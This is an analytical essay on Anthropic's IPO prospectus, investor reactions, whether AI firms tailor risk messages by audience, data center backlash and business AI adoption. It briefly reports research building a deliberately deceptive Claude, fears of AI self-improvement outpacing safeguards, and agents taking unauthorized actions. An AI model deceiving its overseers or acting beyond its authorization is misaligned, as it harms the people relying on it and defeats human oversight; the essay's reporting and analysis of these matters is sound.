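Shareholders couldn't lose more than the value of their shares, because US law generally doesn't make them pay a company's debts. Suppose an AI system did $3 trillion of damage and courts held a company worth $1.5 trillion responsible. The owners would lose their $1.5 trillion and the victims would bear the rest. The share price can reflect the owners' loss, but an investor who cares only about her own money has no reason to count the victims' loss. Even well-informed investors would therefore pay too much for the shares from society's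 point of view.

Anthropic could also suffer from another company's mistakes. It says that a serious incident involving any frontier AI might bring public backlash and sweeping regulation. Anthropic can't remove this risk by being careful itself, so its shareholders have a financial reason to want safety rules for the whole industry.

### The warning about faster progress

On November 2 Anthropic amended the filing to say it might soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarizes a TechCrunch article. The company hadn't found that any current model exceeded the threshold, but it was still evaluating the data. It also admitted that it hadn't always noticed significant accelerations promptly, and that it might miss one again.

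This warning is unusual because it concerns Anthropic's own work in the near future, and later events could prove it wrong. It also has some outside support from METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising nearly twice as fast as before. But Anthropic wrote the threshold itself, decides when it has crossed it, and committed to very little by saying "may".

Anthropic also said that it doesn't currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. To keep people in control of development, it was considering changes to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how it handles severe risks. The version then in force, dated July 8, covers risk reports, outside reviews and commitments related to competitors.

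Investors could easily read the same news as a reason to buy. According to thezvi's summary of the October filing, Anthropic's business plan centers on using AI to improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. A shareholder who accepts this would be alarmed to hear that the threshold was far away. The filing therefore gives investors a financial reason to hope for the development that Anthropic says could outpace its safeguards.

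### How the filing compares with others

Risk factors take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, or 28 percent. Boston 25 News compares this with SpaceX, the rocket company that also develops AI and went public in June. SpaceX's risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most about 15 percent. In Anthropic's September draft, risk factors took up 80 of 261 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The Business Times noted that the draft's risk section was more than twice as long as its description of what Anthropic does.

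The length of the prospectus's risk section exaggerates how much Anthropic says about catastrophe, because most of the topics it covers are ordinary business problems. Anthropic could lose a copyright case or fail to keep key staff. Two customers without long-term contracts provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue. The company is also fighting the Pentagon in court over being labeled a risk to the military's supply chain. Two companies with the same view of the risk of human extinction could therefore publish risk sections of very different lengths.

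OpenAI would be the most useful comparison, but it had filed only a confidential draft. It is considering a listing in 2027, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had delayed its share sale to address safety concerns.

OpenAI had warned investors about transformative AI years earlier, in very different terms. In a notice to investors in its for-profit arm, it said it would be wise to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI. It also warned that investors could lose everything and that its duty to its mission came before any profit. OpenAI still offered its first investors returns of up to 100 times their money, and Microsoft alone committed about $13 billion to it.

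The warnings in Anthropic's filing are mainly about AI that does harm, while OpenAI's notice applied even if everything went well, because money may be of little use if AI makes goods abundant. OpenAI's notice also had a practical purpose, since investors who had agreed that their money was close to a gift would find it harder to complain if OpenAI put its mission ahead of their returns. So the notice may be no better evidence of what OpenAI's leaders expected than a risk factor is of what Anthropic's leaders believe.

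### How the shares sold

Anthropic first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It sold 980 million at $83, according to WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*. That raised about $81 billion, more than any previous IPO. *ANT Falls Below Its $83 IPO Price in Its Fourth Session* (Ali, 2026) reports that seven chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. The banks then used their option to buy extra shares, which took the public sale to $93.5 billion.

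The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) quotes an analyst who said that investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available. This somewhat exaggerates demand, because investors who expect to receive only part of their order often ask for more than they want. Even so, Anthropic sold more shares than planned, and at a higher price, about two weeks after saying that AI might soon sharply speed up its own development.

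The enthusiasm didn't last long. The prices in the table come from The National, Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Slips Below IPO Price In Premarket* and Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026).

| Date in November 2026 | Price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 18, offer | $83.00 | – |
| 19, first trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 23, close | $87.64 | +6% |
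| 24, close | $81.91 | −1% |

Among the dozen biggest US listings since 2008, only Uber and Facebook fell below their offer price faster, according to figures cited by Ali. The whole technology sector was also unsettled. Nvidia had removed Jensen Huang as chief executive and then reinstated him on November 23, and its shares fell almost 6 percent the next day. *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) mentions high AI valuations, heavy spending on computing and rising interest rates. Employees and some other insiders could also sell up to about 316 million shares from the first day, which added to the supply.

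Nothing in these accounts suggests that the warnings about extinction made buyers reconsider. Buyers had known about the warnings for weeks, so the warnings can't easily explain why the price rose on Thursday and fell on Tuesday.

### Senator Warren and the buyers who made no choice

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, took the passage about humanity seriously, at least as grounds for questions, and wrote to Amodei the day after the filing came out. In her letter, quoted in Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant*, she contrasted Anthropic's warning with its plan to sell shares and argued that so much new capital would speed up the technology while its safety was still being debated. She also worried that a company this large could make the financial system less stable.

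Warren asked ten questions and wanted answers by November 3, according to Infobae's *Warren advierte que la salida a bolsa de Anthropic obligará a fondos* (2026). On November 18 she said that Anthropic "fails to answer" for the threats to retirement savings and the financial system. She called on the SEC to protect investors and on Congress to pass safeguards for advanced AI, according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat*. The sale went ahead the next day.

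Warren's point about index funds affects what we can infer from the sale. An index fund buys shares in every company on a published list, in fixed proportions, without judging whether any of them is a good investment. This year, the companies that compile these lists dropped their waiting periods for adding newly public companies. By one estimate, index funds could buy up to 30 percent of the shares offered by the end of 2026. A teacher whose pension is in one of these funds may own part of Anthropic without having heard of its prospectus.

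Most of this buying was still to come when the shares fell below $83. MSCI, which compiles some of the lists, was due to add Anthropic on November 30, and the Nasdaq-100 might follow on December 21. Investors who had chosen to buy therefore largely set the early prices, though some may have bought only because they expected index funds to push the price up.

### What buying the shares reveals

Some buyers probably didn't believe the warning, or skipped it as legal boilerplate. Brokers who recommended the shares gave ordinary business reasons, such as Anthropic's strong position with corporate customers. The broker Oppenheimer forecast revenue of $275.1 billion in 2028. That is about 60 times what Anthropic took in during 2025 (about $4.6 billion), but it is less than 0.3 percent of the world's annual economic output, so reaching it wouldn't require another industrial revolution.

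Other brokers' views of the future were closer to Anthropic's. Canaccord, which also recommended the shares, expects AI to progress from helping employees to completing the work itself, which would let AI companies earn money that employers now spend on labor. Canaccord describes this as a larger market, but the same change frightens many workers. Investors who agree with Canaccord may understand the economic stakes well and welcome them.

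A buyer may also believe the warning and think the possible gain is worth the risk. Suppose she sees a 10 percent chance that an AI disaster makes the shares worthless, a 20 percent chance that they become five times as valuable, and a 70 percent chance that they keep their value. On average, she would end up with 1.7 times her money.

The risk of extinction gives her even less reason to choose a different investment because, as thezvi points out, Anthropic's stock and bonds perform identically if everybody dies.

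A disaster that ruins Anthropic but leaves her alive is different, because her other savings would keep their value. If a share would otherwise be worth $92, a 10 percent chance of such a disaster should lower the price to about $83. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question for investors is how "model misbehavior" affects whether AI companies can grow.

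We can't see such a discount in the share price, because nobody knows what the shares would be worth without the risk. They fell by about a third from their peak on the first day to their low on the fourth, so we couldn't distinguish a 10 percent difference from the other movements. Anthropic's debt is a somewhat better guide, since lenders lose money if the company goes bankrupt but gain little if it does very well. thezvi put the yield on its lower-ranking debt at around 8.5 percent and thought this fair compared with other bonds. If he is right, lenders weren't asking for much extra interest to cover the risk of an AI disaster, but this is one writer's judgment, not a study of bond prices.

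Some investors may have had moral doubts but bought anyway because staying out would change nothing. Orders came to six times the available shares, so somebody else would have bought theirs. This reasoning is weaker for investors as a group, because a failed share sale would have made the roughly $900 billion of promised spending much harder to pay for. It wouldn't have stopped Anthropic's work at once, since the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, against commitments of more than $70 billion for the following 12 months.

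Buyers could even believe they were making AI safer. In their letter in the prospectus, the founders say they started Anthropic largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, and the company presents the share sale as a step toward reducing the risks. But new shareholders have little power to hold the company to this aim. According to thezvi, a single special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on normal matters, however many shares the public buys.

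Amodei sold about $280 million worth of shares in the offering, but the sale is a poor clue to what he believes about the company's future. Business Today reported that each founder would keep a stake worth more than $18 billion, so he sold less than 2 percent of his holding. Someone who expected disaster could have sold that much, but so could someone who merely wanted some cash.

Anthropic had no public share price when it published and amended its prospectus, so investors' reactions will be easier to study now that its shares trade daily. If the company announces that it has crossed its threshold for AI-driven progress, researchers can do an event study of the share price. A jump would suggest that investors see faster self-improvement mainly as an advantage, but a fall would be harder to interpret, because investors might fear an accident or a new law, or might have expected the announcement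 sooner.

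## Whether companies change their message to suit the audience

If AI companies change what they say about the stakes to please whoever is listening, we should see the same company describe the same development differently to investors, lawmakers, customers and the public in the same period. We should also see its message change after public opinion does.

Differences in emphasis are weak evidence that a company changes its message to suit the audience, because a finance chief talking to fund managers will naturally spend more time on chips than on human extinction. It would be stronger evidence if a company promoted a development to one group while warning another group against it.

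Researchers have done very little systematic work on this. A good study would collect everything a company said over several years, remove the names, dates and audiences, and have readers score how large and how likely each statement makes the danger sound. Counting how often executives say "AI" on earnings calls is easier, but it measures the word's popularity rather than whether executives tell different groups different things. Most of the evidence is therefore individual statements, and a critic who chooses them carefully can make almost any company appear to change its message to suit the audience.

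### Anthropic's pitch to investors in 2023

The Future of Life Institute compares two Anthropic documents from 2023. In a public essay, the company warned that using advanced AI in AI research could speed up catastrophic risks. In a leaked investor presentation, it promised a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". If "self-teaching" meant AI building its own successors, Anthropic was offering investors what it had warned the public about.

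TechCrunch, which reported the leak in April 2023, linked the phrase to constitutional AI, a technique in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers using a list of written principles. The technique is mainly a way of making a model behave well, so the phrase is poor evidence of a hidden plan for recursive self-improvement.

TechCrunch also quoted a passage that is better evidence of a difference between audiences. In it, Anthropic told investors that its future models could "begin to automate large portions of the economy" and that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. That summer, Anthropic showed the public its safety research. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a meeting at which Evan Hubinger presented a plan to build a deliberately deceptive version of Claude and test whether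 standard training could remove the deception.

But Vox also reported that Anthropic thought it had to build advanced models itself to lead on safety. Readers could have learned from this that the company intended to compete at the frontier, though not that it was telling investors that competitors might never catch up with the winners.

### Danger and advantage in 2026

The statements from 2026 are easier to compare, because Anthropic discussed self-improvement with both audiences within about five months.

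| Date in 2026 | Where | What Anthropic said about self-improvement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 4 | Public essay | It could bring "enormous good" but might increase the risk of losing control | Anthropic |
| September 12 | Dario Amodei's public essay | Companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all" | Future of Life Institute |
| October 26 | Prospectus | New models could arrive too fast for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them | CBS News |
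| November 10 | Video for investors | Claude will be able to discover cheaper ways of training models by itself | Willison |

The video was part of Anthropic's roadshow, the round of presentations a company gives investors before it sells shares. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, transcribed it. In the video, co-founder Tom Brown explains "compute multipliers", which are discoveries that let a company train the same model with less computing power. If a model needs 100 units of compute, a fourfold multiplier cuts this to 25. The company can instead keep using 100 units and train a model that would previously have needed 400. Multipliers also compound, so a twofold and a fourfold one together would cut the compute needed to an eighth.

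This video is probably the source of Max Tegmark's claim that Anthropic's executives boast to prospective investors that self-improvement is their "competitive advantage". The Future of Life Institute gives no source for the quoted phrase. In the video, Brown says compute multipliers "create a competitive advantage for us that's hard to replicate". He then says progress could accelerate further "as we approach recursive self-improvement", because Claude will find multipliers on its own.

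So Tegmark's quotation applies the words to the wrong thing, but his summary of the pitch is fair. Brown argued that multipliers give Anthropic an advantage and that self-improvement will produce more of them. In this passage he didn't mention the danger that Amodei had stressed in September. The pitch was also not private, since Willison had published his transcript a week before Tegmark's statement.

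Investors who watched Brown could also read in the prospectus that new models might outpace the company's safeguards. Anthropic therefore gave the same audience two accounts of self-improvement. The video, a sales presentation, was much more optimistic than the prospectus, which exposes Anthropic to lawsuits if it leaves out a serious risk.

The public had also heard some of the good news first. On September 17 Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26 percent of its model research and development under human supervision, up from almost nothing in February. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the company as saying that society should "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows". Anthropic also urged other developers to publish similar figures. This is evidence against the idea that Anthropic kept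 its progress on self-improvement for investors.

Investors did get some new information, but it was less precise than it looked. One slide shows Anthropic's compute multiplier for coding rising from July 2024 to October 2026. Jacob Coxon called the chart "insane" and said it was a major factor in his resignation. He left in September, so he must have meant an earlier version or the data behind it. He thought it showed that algorithms were improving faster and faster, but accepted that it did not strictly imply that better software alone would cause an intelligence explosion.

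The chart's vertical axis has no numbers, and according to a footnote, its points are based on internal approximations and are only illustrative. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026) reports that Omar Khattab of MIT thought the footnote left the chart empty of content, while Thariq, who had worked on Claude Code until October, thought it was standard legal wording. Anthropic didn't comment, and one website could not independently confirm where the slide came from. Even if the slide is genuine, investors learned less from it than anyone could learn from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed.

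Anthropic's offer sheet mentions a more than fourfold rise in "compute efficiency" between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. This figure, too, is easy to misread. It measures revenue per unit of compute, so it could rise because customers paid more, even if research had not become any faster.

### What OpenAI told investors, lawmakers and users

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI changes its message for investors, because the draft prospectus it has filed is still confidential. Its old notice to investors advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", which was at least as startling as anything in its public essays. The notice was also consistent with the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, since it would be hard to know what money was for if AI did most of the valuable work.

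Sam Altman was more guarded with lawmakers. At a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a sentence Altman wrote in 2015 that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said it was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". Two weeks later he signed the public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

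A senator could easily have left that hearing without realizing that Altman took extinction seriously. But Altman also proposed that the government license the most powerful models, which suggests he wasn't trying to convince lawmakers that AI is harmless. He may have feared that talk of extinction would sound absurd in a hearing and distract senators from his proposal. Nate Soares has criticized people who worry about superintelligence for playing down the danger because they fear sounding absurd.

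Users probably hear the least about the stakes, because they know OpenAI mainly through a product meant for everyday tasks. In its lawsuit, Florida argues that telling users less amounts to concealment. OpenAI has discussed the largest risks in public essays, so it is hard to argue that the company hid them from everyone, but easier to argue that a parent who let her child use ChatGPT had no reason to read the essays.

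### How the talk about jobs changed

In 2025, Amodei predicted that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, according to Big Technology. By the time of Anthropic's share sale, he was instead calling AI a multiplier of output.

His co-founder Jack Clark was similarly upbeat in a June 2026 interview with the libertarian magazine Reason. Clark described AI as a "universal teacher" and said it could take over bureaucratic work so that people could return to the parts of their jobs that use their skills or mean more to them (Gillespie, 2026, *Anthropic Co-Founder*). He said the makers of Ozempic, for example, had cut about two months of work on clinical trial results to a week with Anthropic's help. Relief from bureaucracy is a good pitch to libertarians, but Clark had been asked for AI's biggest selling point, so we can't infer much from his cheerful answer.

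In August Clark and Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, appeared on a Bloomberg podcast for listeners interested in finance. Their subjects included changes in hiring and the slower spread of AI through the economy, according to The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. The slower spread of AI is a much less alarming subject than the sudden loss of half of all entry-level office jobs, but both could happen, since jobs could disappear quickly once companies reorganize.

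Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* mocks AI companies for backing away from "the human replacement thing" because angry people had become "a political headache". The dates fit this explanation, because companies softened their language after a sharp rise in the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

The timing could also reflect an honest loss of confidence in the forecast, since the data by August 2026 were mixed and showed no AI jobs crisis. Amodei and Clark didn't abandon the warning either. Anthropic said in its prospectus that AI might bring economic disruption "similar to what has happened with previous technologies but greater in magnitude", according to Hindustan Times. It also pledged $200 million to work with governments on how AI will change economies and societies. When Anthropic's shares began trading,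 Amodei again named economic disruption as a danger.

Anthropic's warnings about losing control of AI became stronger in the same months that its language about jobs became softer. A company simply trying to calm people would presumably have softened both. Anthropic might still have been responding selectively to public opinion, since fear of unemployment affects more people's daily lives than fear of superintelligence. But evidence of faster AI research was accumulating while evidence of mass unemployment was not, so a company that only followed the evidence would have changed its message in much the same way.

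### From AGI to superintelligence and self-improvement

OpenAI built its 2018 charter around the term "AGI". By 2025 several companies were also using the more ambitious word "superintelligence". In a public letter in July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence" that would help people pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with companies that he said wanted to automate all valuable work and leave people living on a share of the output. He mentioned new safety concerns, but mostly presented an alarming technology as a personal assistant.

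Sixteen months later Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned publicly that people could lose control of AI. The emphasis had changed markedly, though the two men were writing on different occasions and Meta had far more evidence by then. The White House had meanwhile also adopted the term, which was once used mainly in philosophy and science fiction, and spelled it "super intelligence" in official announcements.

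Recursive self-improvement became the next fashionable term after Anthropic's June 2026 essay. Anthropic told Axios that it had always found it best to "socialize the concept", which suggests it was deliberately getting people used to the idea. In September OpenAI published two pieces on self-improvement on the same day. Willison joked that the abbreviation "RSI" was OpenAI's "new AGI" and noticed that one of the pieces never spelled it out. AI researchers would understand the abbreviation, but many other readers would probably take it to mean repetitive strain injury.

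Rivalry between companies explains these changes better than a wish to reassure the public. "Superintelligence" is a more frightening word than "AGI", because it implies a machine that outperforms everybody. But once several companies say they will soon build AGI, a company that wants to sound more ambitious has to promise something beyond it. OpenAI also had reason to be careful with the term "AGI", because its agreement with Microsoft attached a financial condition to it.

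Anthropic used its preferred term, "powerful AI", with both investors and the public. The term appears in its prospectus, and Amodei had used it two years earlier in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he complained that "AGI" carried too much science-fiction baggage. The prospectus also did little to make the technology sound modest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* quotes Anthropic as telling investors that it could offer "potentially decisive influence over a broad range of human undertakings".

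### Public hostility as a business risk

Companies that depend on public tolerance have good reason to track opinion. In August 2026, before anyone outside Anthropic had read its prospectus, CNBC reported that the company would list negative feeling about AI and data centers as a key risk. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, was already meeting potential investors in San Francisco. They asked him what would happen if data center construction slowed, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO faces AI, data centre backlash*.

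According to Raimonde's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*, Anthropic said that data centers had caused "public controversy and regulatory scrutiny" over their environmental effects and their use of land and water. It added that regulators might make it harder to secure power if people believed the company was raising utility bills. Anthropic therefore treats the backlash as a practical problem, whether or not it is actually raising bills.

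Anthropic also said that opponents had become better organized and were coordinating across different areas, and that its fame might draw attention to projects linked to it. Most of its data centers are in the United States. TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema* reports that the company was building up a network abroad to reduce its dependence on the country. If so, American opinion is already influencing where the company builds.

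The risk had become large by the time Anthropic listed it. In the first three months of 2026, developers delayed or canceled at least 75 data center projects worth more than $130 billion. Active opposition groups increased from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the end of March, according to research reported by Fortune (2026). Several of Anthropic's largest agreements involve sites in Texas, including one for $35 billion and part of another for $50 billion. In November Texas elected a governor who had campaigned partly on restricting data centers, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. But an analyst quoted in the same source pointed out that developers can move a blocked project elsewhere, though this takes time and money.

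NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic had warned that customers, governments, employees and advocacy groups might turn against it for taking positions on political and social questions, or for failing to take them. The company therefore has a commercial reason to consider how people will react both to what it says and to its silence.

SpaceX, which also develops AI, went public a few months earlier without a comparable warning about opposition to AI itself, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*. It did mention that offensive images from its chatbot, Grok, might cause a backlash among users or advertisers. Lawyers usually put too many risks in a prospectus, so Anthropic's warnings could just be caution. The comparison suggests that its lawyers did more than copy a standard list, though opposition to AI also grew between the two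 filings.

Anthropic's executives knew the company had a reason to change its public warnings to protect its business, but none of this evidence shows that it did.

### Political money, lawsuits and advertising

AI companies and their backers also try to change public policy directly. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political group that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It supports candidates who favor lighter AI regulation, and it started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards and is led by two former members of Congress.

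These donations are some evidence of whether the companies meant what they said in public. Anthropic spent money to elect people who shared its stated view on regulation, so it told the public and politicians roughly the same thing. David Sacks could reply that a company seeking rules that hurt its rivals would spend its money the same way. Brockman's donations are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's public support for oversight, though he gave his own money, not the company's.

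Elon Musk spent more than $276 million to help the Republican Ken Paxton in the Texas Senate race, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*. That is far more than Anthropic donated, but Musk has so many business and political interests that it would be a mistake to count the money as AI spending.

Candidates who oppose data centers have used the backlash in their campaigns. By August 2026, Democrats and Republicans had spent more than $35 million on campaign ads opposing data centers. Nearly 8 percent of video ads mentioned data centers, up from 1 percent a year earlier. In a private memo that month, the committee that works to elect Republican senators warned Senator Jon Husted that his record on data centers was "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". The committee predicted that if he lost and data centers were blamed, other politicians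 would avoid data centers.

The memo, which came from a political party, is one of the few private documents on AI opinion that have become public. Companies and super PACs presumably test which messages work on voters, but they have little reason to publish the results. If OpenAI or Anthropic had found that "curing cancer" won people over while "superintelligence" scared them, outsiders would probably not know.

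When persuasion fails, companies sometimes try to build despite local opposition. Developers sued Saline Township in Michigan and Chatham County in North Carolina over zoning decisions that blocked their data centers. In 2025 West Virginia reduced local governments' power over such projects, though New Hampshire's legislature defeated a similar bill the next year, according to Fortune (2026). A developer that expects to win in court, or whose state has taken the decision away from local government, has less reason to change its message to persuade residents.

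Advertising to customers involves a simpler kind of selection. In February 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials that mocked OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT by showing chatbots slipping advertisements into their advice. The commercials didn't address the risk of losing control of AI, though few people would expect a 30-second commercial to discuss extinction. Far more people probably saw them than have read Amodei's essays, so the people least interested in AI policy were also told the least about AI's dangers.

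Investors can get a similarly narrow account. In May 2026 Rao discussed Anthropic's spending on computing in an interview about its investments. The main points in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* all concern buying chips and using them efficiently. About a month later, Anthropic published its essay warning that self-improvement might make AI harder to control. Both messages could be sincere, but someone who heard only one would have a very incomplete idea of what the company was doing.

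### Why else the message might change

A company can change its message for reasons other than what people want to hear, most simply because it has new evidence. Amodei had said he wanted to speak more forcefully as powerful systems came closer. He did so in 2026, even though Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and polls already showed widespread hostility to AI.

In February 2026 Amodei also told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the biggest surprise of the previous three years was "the lack of public recognition" of how close AI was to matching and surpassing people. He thought it "absolutely wild" that people were still arguing about the same old political issues. This fits someone trying to change public opinion better than someone adjusting his message to match it, whether he is sincere or, as Jensen Huang and others suspect, trying to increase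 demand.

US rules also limit how a company may promote its shares outside the prospectus, so executives are often more careful about what they say in the months before a share sale. This caution may have contributed to the softer language about jobs. It can't explain why Amodei published an essay in September about losing control of AI, since a cautious lawyer would surely have preferred him to wait.

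In early 2026, Anthropic responded to competition by dropping its promise to pause training if it could not make its models safe enough. This was one of the company's most criticized changes. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors continued. Fortune (2026) notes that the new policy committed Anthropic to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts, but left it much less constrained by its own rules.

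Anthropic has told the public and investors the same thing, that no company should slow down alone. In June it told the public that the world should slow down "if it were possible". According to thezvi, the prospectus makes clear that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own, apart from giving outside evaluators access. Anthropic's decisions to give up its own commitment to slow down and then to call for an industry-wide slowdown both follow from this belief, though together they can look dishonest. Consistency across audiences does not show whether the belief is a good reason or a convenient excuse.

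It is less clear whether Anthropic changes its message for lawmakers. It has publicly called for regulation, but the Future of Life Institute says experts overwhelmingly criticized a draft Anthropic bill, leaked in October 2026, for weakening state laws and doing too little about catastrophic risk. If that is right, lawmakers got a milder proposal than the company's warnings would suggest. But the institute was campaigning against Anthropic when it wrote this, and a company might propose a modest bill because it thinks nothing stronger could pass.

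What executives say about jobs may provide a better test in future. If unemployment among office workers rises sharply and executives return to their earlier warnings, they were probably following the evidence. If they keep describing AI as a multiplier while their own data show it is replacing people, they are probably responding to customers, voters or shareholders. Anthropic publishes an economic index of how people use Claude, so outsiders could check part of this without access to its internal polling.

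## What customers understand, and what companies choose to release

Customers can punish an AI company faster than voters can, because customers can cancel a subscription without waiting for an election. Whether this makes AI safer depends on what customers worry about and whether buying a different product would help.

### What business customers worry about

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Nearly nine in ten said their organizations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. Government surveys found much lower use, with 17 to 20 percent of American businesses using AI between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

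Much of the difference probably comes from who answered. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organizations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, while most American businesses are small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when firms with more employees counted for more. Most firms that used AI used it in three or fewer areas, such as marketing or IT.

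Business customers mostly worry about problems within their own company. For *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), McKinsey surveyed people who work on AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organizations. About 74 percent called inaccuracy a highly relevant risk, and 72 percent said the same of cybersecurity. Nearly two-thirds named security and risk as the main barrier to wider use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

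Tinkoff and colleagues asked which of 15 risks organizations were working to reduce. The list ranged from inaccuracy, privacy and copyright to job losses, political stability and national security. It did not include human extinction or permanent loss of control over AI, so we can't tell from the answers how many managers fear either one.

Asking a company about superintelligence would have been odd, because a bank can check a chatbot's answers before customers see them but can't do much about a superintelligence that somebody else is building. A manager who privately expects a catastrophe will still work on errors and data leaks, because those are the problems her employer pays her to solve. These surveys therefore measure which risks affect a company's decisions, not what its managers believe.

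One risk on McKinsey's list, "unauthorized or unintended action", falls under both kinds of worry. It is an everyday business problem when an agent emails the wrong client, and the Hugging Face breach was a far more serious example. The companies that earned the most from AI were much more likely than others to be working on this risk. They also used more agents, so they had more to lose if one went wrong. Only 92 respondents belonged to this group, but the result suggests that some customers encounter a small version of the control problem at work.

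### What businesses expect from AI

Some business customers have expected AI to cut jobs faster than it has so far. In 2025, 32 percent of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their organization's workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14 percent said that this had happened, yet 39 percent expected cuts in the next year.

Businesses predict their own use of AI much better. TechInformed reports that in late 2025 just over 20 percent of American businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and that just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. But someone can know which software her company will buy next spring without having any idea what AI might do to the economy in ten years.

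Many businesses see no use for AI. The NC Department of Commerce found that 63 percent of North Carolina businesses that didn't plan to use AI in the following six months said it wasn't applicable to their operations. About 22 percent cited a lack of knowledge about AI, about as many cited privacy or security, and only 7 percent cited cost. A hairdresser who calls AI "not applicable" may be right about every product on sale today, but her answer doesn't show whether she has thought about what comes later.

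Some employees avoid AI on principle. *Why your employees aren't using AI* (Jones, 2026) reports Gallup data in which nearly half of the workers who didn't use AI had ethical objections or worried about privacy and security. That figure combines several reasons, so we can't tell whether any of these workers avoided AI because they feared a catastrophe.

The people who approve the purchase of an AI product may know it less well than the people who use it. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 17 million messages from 1,764 organizations that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large employers. Six months after the purchase, early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones, and marketing staff sent more than executives. All five researchers were OpenAI employees or contractors, but they had access to records that outsiders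 don't have.

### Judging AI by the version one uses

Half of American adults had used AI in the previous week, according to a survey of more than 2,000 people in Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*. New England Public Media (2026) reported in June that most Americans who use AI use a free version. OpenAI then let free users send its default model 10 messages every five hours before moving them to a weaker one. Subscribers paying $20 a month could send up to 1,280 messages a day. A free user whose eleventh question gets a poor answer may conclude that AI is bad at that kind of question, even though a better model would have answered it well.

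In an April 2026 post copied by Thread Reader, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote that many people had tried free ChatGPT the previous year and let it influence their views of AI too much. He said they were laughing at mistakes that revealed little about the newest agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

ChatGPT's voice mode is one example. When Willison (2026) wrote about it, the voice mode gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, and he concluded that it ran on a much older and weaker model. He thought many people would expect the AI they can speak with to be the smartest one. Karpathy pointed out that the voice mode failed very simple questions while the best paid version of Codex could work on a programming task for an hour.

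Even customers who pay for the best model may not see what it can do, because that depends on the tasks they give it. Someone who asks it for recipes will notice little improvement over last year's model, while a programmer may notice a great deal.

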